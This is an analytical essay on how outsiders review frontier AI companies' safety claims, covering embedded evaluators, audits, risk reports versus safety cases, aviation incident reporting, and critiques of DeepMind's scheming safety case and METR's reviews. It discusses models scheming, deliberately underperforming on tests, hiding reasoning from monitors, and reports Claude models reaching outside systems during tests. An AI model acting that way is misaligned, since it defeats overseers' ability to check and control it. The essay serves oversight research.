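In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks this proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

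EconoTimes reported that Anthropic began hosting outside evaluators in October, starting with six people from METR, and gave them company equipment and workspace. Anthropic likens them to resident bank examiners and says it cannot veto their reports and can make only narrow redactions. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It looks for evaluators who know how tests can go wrong and hold no equity in the company. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate for Anthropic, but with less access and more limited rights to publish.

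METR had much weaker rights under its previous terms, which three of its staff describe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based their review of Anthropic's August report on the internal version alone, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

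Anthropic has since redacted much more heavily. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The earlier reviewers had seen far fewer secrets, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that when reviewers get deeper access, the public may get to read less of what they learn.

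OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower, limiting each of the four assessors to an agreed scope. Apollo Research is studying whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

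NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints about the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

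Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. An assessor with a fixed scope answers only the questions that someone thought of when the scope was agreed. Without access to Slack, an assessor might never learn of the plan to give the water-plant model better hacking tools unless an approved employee mentioned it. The case for deep access therefore supports Anthropic's arrangement with METR much better than it supports OpenAI's.

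### A proposal for professional audits

Both companies negotiated these terms privately, one evaluator at a time. Brundage and colleagues want to replace this with a profession of auditors, who would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against agreed standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer, and security and decision-making affect the risk as much as the model does.

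Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This would be the baseline for frontier companies generally, but the most advanced should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues, so for now even an excellent auditor has to take some of what the company says on trust.

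Depending on the level of the audit, auditors would need to interview staff and see the inner workings of models, training processes, and records of the company's decisions and how it allocates computing power. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise documents that no auditor may see. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it held and would lapse when they changed.

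The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. This is the most attractive part of the plan for the quality of decisions, because the people who decide whether to release the model can still see any evidence redacted from the public version.

The paper's 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them were proposing a larger role for their own organisations. They also include Dean Ball, who had earlier joined Kokotajlo in arguing for publishing safety cases, though according to the paper, not every contributor endorses every claim. A company could combine publication with confidential review by publishing most of its safety case and having auditors check the parts it held back.

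### The company's hold over its reviewers

Gyges objects to METR's role, arguing that METR has little independence, too few staff, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

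The comparison with banking is weakest on whether the organisation under review can dismiss its reviewers. A bank examiner works for the government, so a bank that dislikes the findings can't dismiss the examiner. Secrecy matters less when reviewers have power of their own, as in the US Navy's submarine programme, where a submarine needs safety certification before it can operate without restrictions. METR can publish a critical report about Anthropic, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model.

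Evaluators can more easily do without companies' money than without access to their models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But an evaluator would have very little to evaluate if every company shut it out. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with companies had shaped some of its judgment calls, including which redactions it contested.

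Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for a reviewer to notice that one company was doing much less than its rivals.

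Another person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. A company can therefore redact a safety case in good faith, for sound commercial reasons, and still remove the evidence on which the whole conclusion depends.

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees less willing. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts early reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging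 Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation.

OpenAI says the three employees it dismissed mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broke the trust essential to their work. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, and it has not disclosed its specific reasons.

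The three researchers replied in a joint letter on 8 October. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking concerns to the news site *The Information* about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it.

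Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The law probably wouldn't protect the researchers even if they had done what the early reports said. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, who says that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect them. A company with real secrets needs rules about who may share them, and a reviewer who encourages employees to ignore those rules will soon lose access.

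The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so that work did not end. The list of approved employees is closer to the reduced access the letter warned about, although nobody has shown that it is connected to the dismissals. The list at least makes clear to employees whom they may talk to and when, which protects them from a misunderstanding, but it also lets the company see which of them want to talk.

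### What contract terms can fix

Several of these objections have a fairly direct answer in the wording of an agreement.

| Objection | Term that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company can bury a critical report. | The reviewer may publish without the company's consent. | The company can still redact the evidence. |
| The company can hold the report back until the decision is over. | The contract sets a short limit on any delay. | The company may release the model before the reviewer has finished. |
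| Redactions can hide the weakness of a conclusion. | The reviewer may disclose that the company redacted something, and whether the findings depend on it. | Readers know that evidence is missing but can't assess it. |
| The reviewer saw only what the company chose to show. | The reviewer may interview any employee and may publish the limits of its access. | Frightened employees may still keep quiet. |
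| The reviewer hopes for a job at the company. | Both sides disclose their ties, and staff must wait before moving between them. | Friendships and the need for future access remain. |

The ban on vetoes does little without a limit on delay. If a company can postpone a report until a month after it releases a model, it has in effect a veto for that release. OpenAI's right to request delays therefore deserves scrutiny. Some delays are legitimate, since a company may need time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. A fixed limit allows for that, and the reviewer can give the full findings to the board in the meantime.

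The right to disclose redactions is probably the most useful protection for readers, because it lets them know when evidence has been withheld. METR has this right at Anthropic, and used it in November to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A reader can then put less weight on a conclusion that depends on hidden evidence, and a regulator can ask to see that evidence. The right has limits, because some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Apollo has a different right at OpenAI, to explain the limits of its work, which lets readers find out which questions Apollo had no chance to answer.

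If a company chooses its own reviewer, no term in their contract can solve that problem. Somebody else has to choose the reviewer, or at least decide who qualifies. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without something like this, a company that dislikes its reviewer can pick another when the agreement runs out, which for Apollo and Transluce happens within months or weeks.

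## The case for publishing evidence of risk rather than arguments for safety

Kokotajlo wants everyone to read safety cases, and Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors to check companies' safety claims. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, thinks the focus on safety cases is a mistake and that companies should publish risk reports instead. Ajeya Cotra of METR has argued for something similar for different reasons.

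### Why Greenblatt prefers risk reports

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicts that companies won't write safety cases that hold up against the worst risks, and that they won't stop if they fail to. Researchers at such a company would be defending a decision their managers had more or less already made. They would get into the habit of looking for reasons to think the model is safe, and the company would want to look as good as possible.

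The prediction that cases will be weak has some support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a small, seven-part piece of a case about hacking. To be 95% confident in that piece, a reader would have to be 99.3% confident in every part (0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95), and a whole case has many more parts. A company might do better with several independent arguments for the same claim, but we don't yet know whether anyone can reach the confidence that a catastrophic risk calls for.

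Reporting only favorable results can make even accurate evidence nearly worthless. Suppose the company in the water-plant example has ten independent tests, each of which raises an alarm 30% of the time if the model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. A reader initially considers the two equally likely. If the company picks five tests in advance and none raises an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 18% (0.7<sup>5</sup> divided by 0.7<sup>5</sup> + 0.95<sup>5</sup>). If the company instead runs all ten and reports the five best results, the published safety case could look exactly the same, but the chance falls only to 49%, because even a dangerous model will nearly always pass at least five tests out of ten.

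A risk report listing all ten results would solve this problem, but a company could call a document a risk report without listing them. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's post doubted that the label would change what anyone wrote. Greenblatt concedes that companies would still feel strong pressure to play down their problems and relies on outsiders to limit it.

The company would publish a policy on what it redacts, mainly trade secrets with little bearing on risk and information that is dangerous in itself. It would also flag any redaction that made the level of risk harder to judge. Outside reviewers with no financial conflict of interest would check whether the company had followed its policy. Because the policy itself could be bad, they would also say whether each redaction was reasonable and whether it removed key evidence. They could ask for more information and say publicly if they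 didn't get enough.

Greenblatt isn't sure that these outsiders would be much better judges than the staff of the more safety-minded companies. But the public can more easily object when a company shuts out a particular group than when it puts the wrong people on an internal team whose members it may never name. He suggests letting any group apply to be a reviewer if it puts up a large deposit, collects enough signatures or has a government's backing. Its members might also have to promise to take no money from AI companies for five years. If the criteria for choosing among applicants were clear, a company couldn't simply replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one.

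### The burden of proof

Greenblatt also raises an objection to his own proposal. A company that can't show its model is safe shouldn't go ahead, and letting it publish a risk report instead seems to excuse it from trying to show this. The evidence will probably be thin, partly because companies can hide bad news or avoid looking for it. Thin evidence would seem like a reason to pause if the public expected a safety case, because the company would have failed to show its model is safe, but it would seem like permission to continue if the public expected evidence of risk.

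He agrees that the burden of proof belongs on the company, but doubts that insisting on a safety case would shift it there. He expects companies to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead anyone to take strong action. Employees might also look less hard for evidence of risk. He still wants companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and would accept a safety case inside the risk report, next to criticism of it. He thinks outsiders should say that the situation is unacceptable if a company can't demonstrate safety, but should save their loudest campaigning for when the risk is high or the evidence of it is compelling.

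This reply is a political forecast, and its strength depends on whether a regulator can refuse approval. A nuclear regulator can withhold a licence until the operator produces an adequate safety case, so dropping the requirement there would give up a great deal. Where no regulator has that power, a company loses little by publishing a poor case, and evidence of an actual danger is more likely than a safety case to persuade employees, journalists or legislators to act.

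Feakins and colleagues think that Greenblatt's criticism echoes their own complaint about AI safety cases and draws on old debates in safety engineering. They reply that a proper safety case should itself bring together evidence about risk, which is much of what he wants. Engineers have debated "risk cases" before. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the review of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case had missed obvious risks, recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, though they make this point against a different paper, which had suggested reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. The designers of those risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, whereas Greenblatt would allow a safety case inside the risk report, and Anthropic's risk reports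 already come close to doing this.

### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

Cotra argued in September 2026 that people were talking about outsiders "verifying" safety before the science could support it. Companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave well, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the models' behavior or only their scores.

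Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence. Investigators would work more like scientists than like auditors with a checklist. They would start from a hypothesis about risk, look for inventive ways to test it, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they would not have to trust them to make every difficult judgment correctly.

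If companies published evidence of risk, they would learn from one another. Law and etiquette make it hard for competitors to share details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports to learn how others train and monitor models, but those reports rarely give enough detail to copy. Outside scientists could also join the discussion of safety standards, which is hard for them now because companies know so much more. Their incentives differ from those of company staff, because a catastrophe would harm them too but they stand to gain much less from moving fast.

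Publishing evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a lazy one or one that favored the company. Cotra offers METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as an imperfect example. METR explained its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as METR's staff can.

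The first benefit will be the hardest to get, because a company can't copy a rival's monitoring system without the kind of detail the rival would want to redact. Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's November report suggest that evaluators will often fail to get such detail published. The third benefit requires less detail, since a reader can spot a careless method without learning how a company trains its models.

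Publishing evidence without an argument also makes it harder for readers to spot what the company overlooked, a weakness that neither Greenblatt nor Cotra fully deals with. A reader who sees only that the water-plant model solved 2 of 40 hacking exercises has no particular reason to think of the trick email. The gap becomes obvious when the company writes down its assumption that an attacker must exploit a software flaw. A good risk report would therefore need to include the company's reasoning, even if it reached no verdict.

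### Leveson and the engineers

Engineers were debating this well before AI companies adopted safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, defined a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identified. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence that fits it and tend to ignore the rest. She also objected to writing the safety argument after engineers had finished the system.

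*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (White, 2014), a message to a system safety mailing list, is one of several replies from practitioners. White accepts that people who write safety cases mean to argue that a system is safe, since they would hardly begin otherwise, but questions whether that counts as bias. But even an honest author who firmly expects a system to be safe can stop looking once the evidence seems good enough.

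Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil in Britain for ten years, gives a better answer in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agrees that confirmation bias matters and says it is why the British and Australian systems rely heavily on a regulator to challenge each case. Leveson states that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, which Wilkinson disputes because she gives no source. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the claim that the British rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Wilkinson isn't neutral, since he helped develop the British system and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, but he concedes that rigorous evidence is scarce.

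His remedy works only if the regulator thinks independently. In a 2014 exchange on the same mailing list, Andrew Rae relayed Leveson's worry that a regulator who reads a one-sided argument starts to think like its authors. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if this bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from it. The question is fair, but a good safety record can't show that those engineers are free of bias, because aircraft makers have many other ways to catch mistakes.

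Another reply is that some criticisms of safety cases falsely assume that companies write them only at the end of development (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). That works for railways but not for AI, where companies mostly do write them at the end, as Habli and his coauthors complained six years later. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of that bias.

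Engineers can at least make objections part of the process. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) mentions several reports of practitioners adding objections, called defeaters, to the safety cases of real systems to counter the bias. Whoever writes the case has to answer each one with further argument or new evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving some of this work to outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

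Leveson and nearly all her critics accept that people who write safety cases favour their own conclusions. They mainly disagree about whether a challenger can correct for that bias. AI companies in the United States don't yet need a regulator to approve their safety cases, so Leveson's criticism applies more strongly there than it did to North Sea oil.

### Safety theatre and the incentive not to look

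Safety theatre is work that makes a system look safe without making it safer. Leveson's testimony after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, describes two kinds of organisation that produce it. In a "paperwork culture", employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little of it making the system safe. In a "culture of denial", managers want only good news and make sure, subtly or otherwise, that they get it.

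Publicity could make both worse, even when the company publishes a risk report. In the example with ten tests, a safe model has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the company must publish every result, it may have to explain an alarming headline about a harmless model. Running only three tests cuts the chance of a false alarm to 14%, but it also cuts the chance that a dangerous model sets off an alarm from 97% to 66%. The company would have hidden no results, but its executives would know less than if it had run all ten tests privately.

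Researchers on both sides of the review process worry that outside scrutiny could make companies share less. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. Greenblatt adds that a company with an embedded evaluator might share less among its own staff, in case the evaluator reports something embarrassing.

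A rule could remove part of a company's incentive to run fewer tests by fixing a minimum set in advance. Cotra's outside investigators would also help, because they would choose some of the tests. Neither measure would do much to uncover problems that only employees can notice, such as a monitoring system that staff have learned to ignore. Employees have to volunteer that information, and aviation has fifty years of experience in persuading people to do so.

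### What pilots tell NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

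The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to run a system for sharing safety reports because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates accidents. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA's deputy administrator fought a bureaucratic battle to secure strong immunity for people who filed reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

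Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports voluntarily. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, removes identifying details from the text and destroys the original. NASA says no reporter's confidentiality has ever been breached.

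The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it waives any fine or suspension only if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must have had no violation in the previous five years and must have filed within ten days.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the figure now generally exceeds 10,000. The system has collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts have led to small, specific changes. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might misread in bad weather, and the FAA agreed to correct a chart that did not match the one its controllers used. NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger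 reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

Pilots value the scheme. When the government opened a routine review of it in 2025, AOPA encouraged them to write in and help keep it strong (Wiles, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable". NASA does not verify the reports, and warns that they are not a random sample, so a cluster of near misses at one airport may only mean that pilots there know about the scheme. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, congressional auditors complained about the FAA's voluntary programmes more generally, saying that some airlines and staff don't take part and that the FAA doesn't know why particular airlines stay out.

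The best evidence that protecting people who report problems encourages candour comes from air traffic controllers, who used to report relatively little. After they got their own protected reporting programme, they sent in far more reports, and NASA officials found the reports noticeably more candid and detailed (Rosenkrans 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*). This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but it does measure a change in behaviour.

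Aviation keeps these private reports separate from its public investigations. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, has to establish the facts and the probable cause, as its chair, Homendy (2026), explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and anyone can read the final report. Pilots can therefore admit small mistakes in confidence, while the public can still learn who failed and how after a crash. NASA's database is partly public, since anyone can search its reports but nobody can see who wrote them.

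A collision in January 2025 showed how the private half can fail. An Army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had records of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, and controllers at the airport had repeatedly raised concerns, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C.* (2026). The NTSB found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had neither analysed the data properly nor acted in time.

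According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the board also heard that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad". These managers were protecting their reputation inside the agency as much as outside it, so keeping reports private doesn't by itself make people candid. Only a public investigation explained why the warnings had not led to action, and it came only after 67 people had died.

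AI companies could copy the division between private reports and public investigations more easily than the anonymity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of a strange training incident might identify the team, whereas one pilot's near miss looks much like another's. The FAA's waiver also protects pilots from the regulator, while an AI researcher has more reason to fear an employer. NASA's system helps people admit honest mistakes, and NASA said in 2017 that it is not meant for whistleblowing or enforcement. An AI version would therefore do little about a company that deliberately concealed a risk.

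### Four questions that divide the three positions

Supporters of public scrutiny, confidential review and published evidence all want better decisions, and they differ largely over matters of fact.

If company staff catch nearly all errors themselves, none of the three proposals is worth much trouble. Otherwise, the best proposal depends on what staff miss. If outsiders mostly find holes in the reasoning, companies should publish their arguments. If the errors show up only in internal records, auditors with deep access are a better choice. If nobody has run important tests, Cotra's approach is better.

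The case for wider review becomes much stronger if confidential reviewers keep missing dangers for the same reasons, even with good access and real independence. Isolated failures would support it less, since any method fails sometimes and better contracts may prevent some failures.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors would accept large leaks of research in return for better advice, but so far they support this mainly with reasoning and tabletop games. Fields that opened their evidence to outsiders years ago may have results that show whether openness measurably helped.

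Criticism may not affect a decision, even when it is correct. The FAA had the warnings about Reagan National in its own systems, but the helicopter route stayed where it was. A critic who found a fatal flaw in a safety case, publicly or privately, could achieve just as little if nobody with power over the model had to respond.

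## Whether outside reviewers find errors that AI developers missed

Few outsiders have reviewed a safety argument for a frontier model in detail. Most of the record comes from one team's review of Google DeepMind's case on scheming and from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The DeepMind reviewers worked almost entirely from published text, whereas METR's staff read private drafts and could usually ask questions. Comparing the two gives some idea of what private access adds.

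### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

DeepMind argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when staff used it inside the company. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. They knew about safety engineering, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The reviewers don't report that DeepMind revised the safety case.

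DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the stealthiest humans and had basic situational awareness, which means knowing and being able to use facts about itself and its surroundings. By this reasoning, a model that lacks either ability is safe, and DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

Under this structure, the case holds if the model lacks either ability. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the awareness, and that the two doubts are independent. The reader can then be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. If either ability were dangerous by itself, the model would have to lack both, and the reader could be only 64% sure of that.

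The reviewers thought that either ability, awareness or stealth, might be enough without the other. A model with little awareness of its situation could find what it needs in its instructions, because an AI agent's software often supplies details of the network and the task. A model with little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. The first objection seems stronger to me because it only requires engineers to set up the model in the usual way.

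The reviewers also had trouble determining exactly what DeepMind was claiming. In the diagram of the argument, the main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The abstract's wording, "almost certainly incapable", was weaker. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and in another paper it had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

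"Internal deployment" was just as vague. It could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Chrome. A model that can change software used by billions of people needs a much stronger case than one that helps a research team. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had only published it as research.

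### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind estimated how stealthy an AI would need to be by comparing it with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled at hiding its actions. In the diagram, this became the premise that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

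They offered two counter-examples in which faulty software caused large losses, though nobody at either company had needed to hide anything. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

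Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's meets that threshold, and it shows that the premise is false as DeepMind wrote it. But DeepMind was worried about deliberate harm, and both losses were accidental. DeepMind could restate the premise to say that people who want to cause severe harm, and who aren't exceptionally stealthy, get caught before they cause it. An accident wouldn't directly contradict that version.

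Accidents are still relevant because a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and call it a mistake. If CrowdStrike's checks missed an accidental error, they would presumably have missed an identical deliberate one. But the saboteur would have to know in advance which faulty update would get through, and the accidents people hear about are the rare ones that did. Finding such an update would take engineering skill and knowledge of the company's checks, but only modest stealth. The examples therefore suggest that DeepMind's bar for stealth is too high, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused a similar disaster.

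The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a junior trader deliberately made enormous unauthorised bets and hid them. The loss was far above the reviewers' threshold. DeepMind could answer that the trader must have been unusually stealthy, but it would then have to say how stealthy the stealthiest humans are, which it never did.

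### Weak tests and known doubts

DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness. The reviewers noticed that nine of them checked nearly the same thing, which was whether the model would realise it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task. They thought the 11 results were worth about three independent ones. Of the five stealth tests, they found that two gave real support to DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it. In one of the two that gave evidence against it, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being noticed. Overall, the reviewers judged that the results only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

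The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. The first is that Gemini might have scored low on the tests deliberately, and that engineers know of no way to show, by outside testing alone, that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion, the kind of figure they look for in the most dangerous systems. The second is that oversight is difficult because an AI can act faster than a person and produce more work than anyone can check, and it may write some of the code that later monitors it. The third is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls updates and who can stop a release.

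The counter-case about oversight weakens DeepMind's case the most, because DeepMind's bar for stealth depends on AI being overseen at least as well as people are. The other two rely on a standard that probably no AI company could meet, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. Those gaps are a good reason not to base a high-stakes decision on such a case, but they aren't errors that DeepMind had overlooked.

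The reviewers list 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, and credit DeepMind with having already named 10 of them, including the possibility that an AI could act too fast for people to oversee. DeepMind had concluded that the case would hold anyway. The reviewers added the other 10 and objected that a case with unanswered doubts is unfinished.

They raised many of their concerns when they first read the paper, before the structured analysis began, and the members with the most relevant experience raised the most. If that is typical, a published case can attract useful criticism within days if people with relevant experience read it.

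One scenario they described in April soon looked realistic. In it, a researcher tests an AI agent in a badly isolated environment, and the agent reaches real systems without stealth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. None of the incidents was catastrophic, and they happened at a different company, but they show that a model can reach systems outside a test because of someone else's mistake.

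### METR's first two reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, with very different amounts of access.

| Published | Subject | What the reviewers could see | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | About ten weeks |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | About three weeks |
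| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | About seven weeks |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | Internal version of the report only | A "relatively lightweight" review |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 report | Internal version of the report, internal data, about 15 staff interviews | 11 weeks |

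In the first report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that led towards a catastrophe. They argued in part that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Models like this write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor that reads it may catch planned sabotage. The argument is weaker if training has penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, because the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

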